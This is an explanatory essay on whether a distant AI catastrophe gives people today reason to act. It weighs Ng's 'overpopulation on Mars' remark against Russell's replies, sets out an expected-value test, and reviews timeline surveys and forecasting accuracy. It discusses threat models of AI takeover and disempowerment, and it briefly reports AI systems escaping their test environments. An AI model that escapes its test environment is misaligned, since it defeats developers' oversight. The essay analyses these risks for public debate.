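# Whether Distant AI Catastrophe Gives People Alive Today Reason to Act

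## What does it mean to say that a distant AI catastrophe is not worth acting on now?

Some AI researchers think that advanced AI could one day kill every human being or permanently take away humanity's control of its future. A common reply is that such a catastrophe is possible but so far off that people alive today have little reason to act on it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who built AI systems at Google and then Baidu, gave a well-known version of this reply in an interview for *The case against killer robots* (2015). He said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

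Ng's reason was partly that the danger was distant. He said AI might turn evil hundreds of years from now, or maybe thousands. He added that he did not know how to work productively on a danger so far away, and the Mars comparison depends on this second point. In that comparison, people have colonised Mars and pollution is killing them. The problem is pressing, but nobody on Earth in 2015 can do anything useful about it. Ng did not deny that the harm would matter when it came. He also expected human-level AI to need significantly different algorithms, which gives some reason to doubt that safety work on the existing ones would carry over. He worried more about the effect of smart machines on jobs. Fortune (2016) reported that a year later Ng had no objection to other people starting committees on the danger, though he did not want to sit on one.

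### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to start work, because they could not know beforehand how long it would take.

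If a danger is T years away and takes L years to solve, work on it can wait T − L years. Ng's remark is only about T. If T is 300 and L is 30, work can wait 270 years. But if T is 50 and L could be anything from 10 to 80, the last safe date to start may already have passed.

Russell also thought the Mars comparison was misleading. It relies on the intuition that nobody would try to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already putting large amounts of money and talent into making AI more capable. He preferred to compare AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

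In Russell's other story, from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, which the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote with Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, included an earlier version in 2014. In that version, humanity promises to leave the lights on. In 2023 Russell told TIME that humanity had "returned to the office" at the end of March, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

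Both stories assume advance notice of a specific threat, which Ng did not grant. Astronomers can compute an asteroid's orbit, and the aliens sent notice. No such notice exists for AI, and the economist Robin Hanson, in *Russell’s Human Compatible* on Overcoming Bias, objects that a warning about a vague "thing" is a reason to save resources and wait. Russell's stories therefore show that a threat can be far off without it being too early to act, but they leave open whether anyone in 2015 or 2019 had useful work to do.

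### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Here, an AI catastrophe means an outcome in which AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, the lasting loss of human control over humanity's future, whether or not people survive. Russell described a route to each in a November 2026 interview for NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* Disempowerment could come slowly, as people hand more and more of the work of offices, governments and universities to machines, their own abilities weaken, and they grow too dependent to take the work back. Extinction could come quickly, if powerful machines treat humans as a threat and kill them. The slow route is hard to date, since there may be no year in which control visibly passes to machines.

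The horizon is the number of years between now and the predicted outcome. (AI researchers also use "time horizon" to mean the length of task that a system can complete.) AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. Once AI reaches that level, catastrophe might follow immediately, decades later, or never. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the threshold of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation, for instance by doubling the global pace of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable. He chooses this threshold because many plans need to produce results before AI reaches it. The time available to someone deciding when to start may therefore run out well before the predicted outcome.

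### Five claims that people run together

"It is too far off to act on" can mean any of the following:

- Nobody can foresee the event well enough to prepare for it.
- Later harm counts for less.
- People now alive have little at stake.
- Later people will be able to deal with it better.
- Present harms deserve the attention.

Ng's 2015 remarks contain the claims about foresight, later people and present harms, at least in outline. They do not contain the other two.

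In the plain case of Russell's asteroid, all five claims are false. Astronomers know the date, the impact would kill people now in school, deflection takes decades, and no other use of the money matters as much. We also assume that a death in fifty years counts as much as a death today. We can then distinguish the claims by changing one of these conditions at a time.

We can replace the asteroid with a dark object that might strike in five years or in 500, and that no telescope can detect until the week before impact. In 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, gave the same range for human-level AI, as Russell (2022) recalls in *If We Succeed*. Digging shelters now may still be worthwhile, because the impact could kill people alive today and later generations will be no better able to predict it. Ord thinks the date of transformative AI is uncertain in much the same way, and that the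 uncertainty is unlikely to lift until events are so close that only crude responses remain possible.

In the case of the visible asteroid, an economist might apply a discount rate of 5 percent, the yearly rate at which a later harm loses weight. A death fifty years from now would then count about 9 percent as much as a death today, but nothing else in the case would change. The deaths of everyone on Earth would still count as much as some 700 million deaths today, so a person can accept the discount and keep building rockets.

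If there were no discount, the asteroid were due in 2200 and deflecting it took 150 years of work, nobody alive today would live to see the impact, but the work would still have to start soon to save later people. With AI, whether people alive today are at risk depends on when the catastrophe would come. According to the NZ Herald, Russell once expected superintelligent machines within his child's lifetime, meaning 70 or 80 years. A catastrophe that far off would pose little risk to today's pensioners but could kill people who are newborns now.

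Suppose again that the impact is fifty years away, but that in thirty years engineers will have a rocket that can prevent it within twelve months at a tenth of the cost. Then people will be better able to deal with it later, and waiting is right even though the date is certain and the victims are alive today.

The argument for putting present harms first does not depend on the catastrophe being distant. If an epidemic is killing people this year, and a modest budget would end it but would barely nudge an asteroid, the money is better spent on the epidemic. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI. It accepts that AI might match human intelligence and could pose extreme risks, but still puts more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. Ng made the same point more sharply in a Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*,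 writing that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

Each claim can be true without the others, so evidence for one does little to support the rest, and refuting one does not refute the other four. Some of the claims are also hard to hold together. Someone who says that nobody can foresee AI decades ahead cannot consistently be confident that catastrophe is centuries away or that later people will have enough warning, because those are forecasts too.

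### A test for an actionable forecast

A forecast is actionable if it gives someone good reason to do something now that they would not otherwise do. Whether it does so depends on four quantities:

value of acting now = p × H × r × w

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, H the size of the harm, r the share of the risk that the action removes, and w the weight given to the harm because of when it occurs. The product must exceed both the cost of acting and what the same resources would achieve if saved for later. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, which averages outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Russell traces it to the seventeenth-century philosopher Antoine Arnauld.

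The five claims dispute different parts of the test. Doubts about foresight make p and r hard to estimate. Discounting lowers w. If only people now alive count, H is smaller the further away the catastrophe is. The claim that our successors will be better equipped affects the comparison with using the same resources later. Present harms add to the cost, since money spent on AI risk could have gone to reducing them. Ng's original complaint, that he did not know how to work on the problem, is a claim about r, and if r is zero, the product is zero however large the other three factors are.

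In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, prepared for a US Senate forum in 2023, Ng estimated the chance that AI takes over and kills everyone in the next hundred years. He put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other leading systems fail to spot or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that the first system gains the means to do it at less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give a chance of less than 1 in 10 million. Ng meant the calculation to illustrate a method, though he did believe the risk was vanishingly small.

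With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths. A research programme that removed 1 percent of the risk would prevent 8 of them. If the catastrophe is fifty years away and we discount at 5 percent a year, those 8 deaths count as about 0.7 of a death today. If a government will pay $10 million to prevent one expected death (the "value of a statistical life"), the programme is worth about $7 million. A small grant might therefore pass the first half of the test, but a large institute would fail it.

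Russell told NDTV that the heads of the leading AI companies put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more if they succeed in building superintelligence. If only the probability changes, to 10 percent, the same programme is worth about $7 trillion. By contrast, moving the event from fifty years away to ten multiplies the value by only seven. The date matters more than the probability at the distances Ng had in mind in 2015. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a harm 300 years away keeps less than one two-millionth of its weight. Ng's 2023 argument differs from his Mars remark because it rests on a low probability over a century. If that probability is right, the argument would hold even over a much shorter horizon.

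Ng's calculation is open to question. Multiplying the steps works only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. An AI able to get past every other system would probably also be better able to acquire the means of mass killing, so anyone who grants Ng's middle step should raise his figure for the last. His figure for the first step relies on the view that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who shared a stage with Ng, pointed to AI systems that had escaped their test environments at prominent companies. Knowing what people want evidently does not guarantee that a system will do it, though the escapes provide little evidence about the other two steps.

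Even if acting now looks worthwhile, spending the money later may be better. A fund that earns 5 percent a year grows to about 2.7 times its size in twenty years, and its managers may by then know far better what to buy. Discounting the harm does not decide between spending early and late, because the catastrophe falls on the same date either way. The main risk of waiting is that the danger arrives before they spend the money. Russell's point about L also counts against waiting, since thirty years of work begun twenty years from now will not be ready for a danger forty years off.

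### The horizon both sides assumed

In the 2010s, many people thought advanced AI was decades away, whether or not they worried about it. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent answered that it would take more than 25 years. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts saw no threat. Russell had given that answer himself. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that by the same logic the world should ignore climate change. In an extract from *The Precipice* in Nautilus, Ord cites another survey from that year, in which top AI researchers on average gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2061. Russell's own estimate in *Human Compatible*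 was about eighty years.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the debate before ChatGPT in the newsletter *Rising Tide* (Toner 2025). People with "short timelines" thought that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and they wanted to start preparing because preparation could take years or decades. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years or so, and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. The burden of proof was heavily on people with short timelines, and Toner recalls a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. Toner thinks that the debate made sense, whoever was right. It also made sense on the test above, because if advanced AI is at least 30 years away, later people can do the work, provided that it takes less than 30 years.

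The timelines people call "long" have since become shorter. Ord observes in an essay for Forethought that many staunch defenders of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, and Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reports that some people in the industry speak of extinction within the decade. Not everyone expects such rapid change. One reader of Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon take their jobs. In PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, from February 2026, Ng still puts artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can, decades away. That forecast concerns AI's abilities, so it does not replace his estimate of "hundreds of years" for AI turning evil. But someone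 who now calls fifteen years a long timeline is giving the same date that people used a decade ago to argue for starting at once.

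## How far away do forecasters now place these outcomes?

Someone who asks how far off an AI catastrophe is may want any of three dates: the year AI gains some ability, the year people die or permanently lose control, or the last year anyone could prevent the catastrophe. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the last of these the point of no return, after which human decisions make no practical difference to the outcome.

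The deadline for action is the point of no return. Suppose that in 2035 a company builds an AI able to overpower humanity, that in 2036 the AI copies itself beyond anyone's reach, and that it kills people in 2045. A defence ready in 2040 would be four years too late, even though the deaths would still be five years away. T in the formula T − L should therefore be 2036, and work on a defence that takes eight years to develop would have to start by 2028.

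The chance to stop a catastrophe could disappear before the dangerous AI exists. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed Paul Christiano in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, but was speaking for himself. He fears that China could steal the leading labs' models or research secrets while progress is at its fastest, leaving the labs unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. If the methods were stolen before anyone had built the dangerous system, only something like an international agreement could still prevent it. Christiano also doubts that the labs' risk assessments would detect the trouble in time, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

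Surveys usually ask about abilities or catastrophes, so readers have to infer when the point of no return would come. A few people have estimated this directly. In November 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027.

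### What a broad panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

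*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half its panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent. Assuming that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

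The 2050 figure leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does gives AGI about a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the odds become even in the late 2050s. This is rough, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. But the wording makes the dates later than the ability itself, because an AI might be able to do all this work for some time before it was cheap enough to qualify and most of the panel agreed that it did.

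AI could also transform the world without meeting that definition. In the same survey, experts on average gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be at least on the scale of agriculture's. The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI is improving. Its median forecasts were that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3 to 3.5 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

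From 19 May to 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophe, which it defined as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. That threshold is far below extinction, and the definition excludes disempowerment unless people also die in those numbers. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it can by then match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

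| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In both scenarios, half of the century's risk falls before 2050. The panel therefore expects much of the danger within the next 24 years, even though it thinks AGI is more likely to arrive after 2050 than before. Smaller disasters could come sooner. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event ever happens, the median expert gave even odds that the first will come by 2035. Some panellists expected these events to scare governments into taking protective measures before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

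### What people who work on the risk expect

People who work on existential risk give earlier dates and higher probabilities. In February 2026, 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit for leaders and thinkers in the field answered a survey. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. The median respondent gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033, and those who answered a further question gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030. Several said they gave later dates because the definition included manual work. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, but answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

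Someone who expects AGI in 2090 is unlikely to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, so the survey tends to leave out people with long timelines. The gap between this group's 25 percent and LEAP's 2 to 10 percent also comes partly from differences in what the two surveys asked. One attendee put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might kill nobody and so would not count for LEAP. Half of the attendees chose a year from 2031 to 2036 for their even-odds date. That range measures how closely the attendees agree, and each attendee's own uncertainty may be much wider.

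The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI runs out of control within a few years. The project also forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

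In November, after spending 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR staff estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by then.

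Lifland and his fellow forecasters now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without it. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, so a pause would make them wrong without showing that the reasoning was bad.

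The group checked the date by extending several trends. One was AI's "research taste", roughly the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. If it keeps improving at the recent rate, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027. If the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work continues, one arrives in mid-2028. The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several use evidence from the same company.

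Outsiders cannot check much of that evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI published more detailed data about itself and found that, by a similar measure, its rate of progress had increased only slightly. Mowshowitz, who largely shares the AI Futures Project's worries, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent.

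Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he adds that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50%. This second forecast is of a catastrophe rather than an ability, and it has no date. Mother Jones describes the fear that AI could overthrow the government by May 2027 as an outlier, and says that even people in AI safety mostly expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

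### The case for later dates

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, which he discussed with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026). They disagree mainly about whether AI can greatly accelerate its own development without more hardware. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI automates AI research, progress will probably speed up a great deal, and that current weaknesses, such as needing far too much data to learn, will soon disappear.

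Erdil accepts that better AI might get more research out of the same computing power, which would produce still better AI, and so on until ten years of progress took six months. But he thinks the evidence is too weak to make this feedback loop likely. He gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that civilisation needs a plan either way. Erdil's dates have also become earlier. The Forethought essay in which Ord discusses timelines gives Erdil's previous median for automating all remote work as 2045, though that milestone may not be identical to the one in his current forecast.

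The writer Ramez Naam challenges the evidence for short timelines more directly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. He found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark implied. *Mother Jones* adds that recent gains have depended on huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. These are good reasons to doubt a date of 2027, but much weaker reasons to think the predicted AI is still thirty years off, since it could arrive several years later than forecast and still leave little time.

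Some people defend much later dates. Ng still expects AGI to take decades, and LEAP's median answers leave about a 40 percent chance that AGI arrives after 2065 or not at all this century. That is a serious probability, but it is far below the confidence Ng expressed in 2015.

Patel's forecast has moved to earlier dates. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expected AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. One reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

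Ord pointed out that AI systems prove theorems but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields. Patel replies that this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company will accept a training method that works even if nobody can explain it. The reply is persuasive if AI research consists mostly of well-defined problems with answers that can be checked quickly, but Naam's data on messy research tasks are a reason to doubt that it does.

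### Why a single year misleads

Ord's own forecast, which Forethought published earlier in 2026, gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10 percent chance that such AI arrives sooner and a 10 percent chance that it arrives later. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about 1 in 5.

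The distribution is lopsided because the possible dates start now and have no obvious end. Half of the probability lies in the 12 years up to 2038, and the other half is spread over the next century and beyond. Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a similar shape. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year but gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the top of his 80 percent interval was beyond 2050. The thousands of AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave even wider forecasts. According to Ord, their combined 80 percent intervals ran from years to centuries, and the expected wait shortened by about 30 percent between the two surveys.

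Ord thinks much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. If one person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and another answers that 10 to 20 years is more likely, both are right on Ord's distribution. Erdil similarly gives a median of 2040 and a chance of up to 20 percent that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029.

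A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. On Ord's forecast, a safety programme that takes 12 years would be ready by the median date but would still have a 50% chance of being too late. A five-year programme would have about a 20% chance of being too late.

The early cases can also carry a great deal of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI arriving within five years would have a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. With a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives by then, the risk of extinction from early arrival is 1 percent, or 80 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. That 1 percent is more than 100,000 times the risk Ng estimated for an entire century. Someone who plans as though AI will arrive in 2038 leaves out all of this early risk.

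## Can anyone see decades ahead well enough to act on it?

Planning for an early arrival requires a probability of catastrophe as well as a date. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can supply a probability reliable enough for governments to use. They do not object to such forecasts as research, or to companies relying on them privately. But governments impose their decisions on people who disagree, so a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly should justify this to those who lose out with a reason they could accept, rather than a forecaster's hunch.

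### Three ways to justify a probability

Most risk estimates come from counting past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI extinction, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these involved building a superintelligent machine or losing control of one, which are the events in doubt. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help much either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that such a count would give a very low figure, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people fear.

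A probability can also come from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture. There is no equivalent for AI. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Even if they are right, their estimate can't be used to judge whether people would keep control of such an AI.

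The remaining way to estimate the risk is by judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and they do not think a forecaster's good record on other questions makes them reliable. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet a judge would need something like a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure of telling the two apart by their scores.

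The smaller figure comes from a short calculation. Let ε be the lowest probability that the cautious forecaster will give. The two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events, and on those their scores differ by about ε, so their average scores differ by about ε². The random error in an average of N scores shrinks as 1/√N, so N must exceed roughly 1/ε⁴ for the difference to be detectable. That is 100 million if ε is 1 percent, but 10,000 if ε is 10 percent, which a large tournament could collect. So the argument is very strong against anyone who claims to tell 1 percent from one in a million, but a track record could reveal the error of someone who habitually calls rare events 10 percent likely. It still might not show how well that person would forecast AI.

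Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule adds an incentive to guess high, because a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low because, they argue, campaigners use high estimates to justify restrictions and so bear the burden of proof. That is fair in an argument about restrictions, but someone deciding whether to do anything at all about AI risk needs to know about errors in both directions.

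### What forecasters have managed over 25 years

Most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, according to *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Optimists list old predictions that look prescient, and pessimists list embarrassing ones. Many old predictions are too vague to score. The review cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. That was impressively close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion, but populations change slowly, for reasons demographers understand.

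The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who identified the first superforecasters, had kept some forecasts precise enough to score. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers predictions made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Some forecasters had studied these subjects professionally, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

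The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25. They also scored a simple rule that gives every country the average rate of change for the period. That rule has an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the rate.

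| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Looking 25 years ahead, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that did acquire nuclear weapons and 9 percent to those that did not. The border experts did no better than the generalists, and errors about borders grew 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons as the forecasts looked further ahead. If that trend continued, border forecasts looking a little over fifty years ahead would be no better than answering "50 percent" every time.

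This is thin evidence. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. But the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can see more than five or ten years ahead, and they suggest that how well people can forecast depends at least as much on the subject as on how far ahead they look.

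Whether AI is more like nuclear proliferation or more like borders depends on what people are trying to forecast. The nuclear experts had concrete things to look for, such as an active weapons programme, a serious threat from abroad, and allies or sanctions that might change a government's mind. People who forecast AI's abilities can similarly look at spending, computing power and test results. There is much less evidence for forecasting an AI takeover, and there are no past cases.

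Tetlock's 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The nuclear experts put the chance at 5 percent and the generalists at 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73, where a higher score is worse. Forecasters who give catastrophe a low probability will look better every year until one happens, so a good record in quiet decades is weak evidence for a low estimate of AI risk.

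### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts estimate the main threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds, and offered money to those who succeeded. It published the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups differed most on AI, where the median specialist put the chance that it would cause extinction at 3 percent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. The specialists also disagreed widely among themselves, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent.

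Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views during four months of discussion. Participants have since blamed slow comment threads, team loyalties and feedback that took more than a week to arrive. The two groups also differed in ways that had little to do with expertise. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. Dropout rates also differed, at 51 percent for the experts and 19 percent for the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

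The organisers had hoped that short-term questions would show who was right about the long term. But Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that the two sides often agreed about the next few years while disagreeing strongly about 2100. If both sides expect the same events by 2030, those events will not be evidence for either side. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a follow-up study that traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

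By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening so soon, and specialists 8.6 percent. On three other questions, about tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, AI scored much higher than expected. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average chance of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent.

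Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green hydrogen, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple formula that extended existing trends.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who used these extinction estimates should prefer those from the superforecasters, because earlier research found that specialists forecast worse. The scores do not support that advice, since the two groups were about equally accurate across the resolved questions and the superforecasters were further off on AI.

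Still, a forecaster can be wrong about the speed of AI progress and right about extinction. Someone who gave 0.38 percent because they expected slow progress should now give more, but someone who expected people to keep control of even very capable machines has little reason to change their estimate. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The errors are therefore better evidence for earlier AI timelines than for a higher chance of extinction once advanced AI arrives.

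### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question sometimes affects the answer more than anything the respondent knows. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample instead filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", and their median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million.

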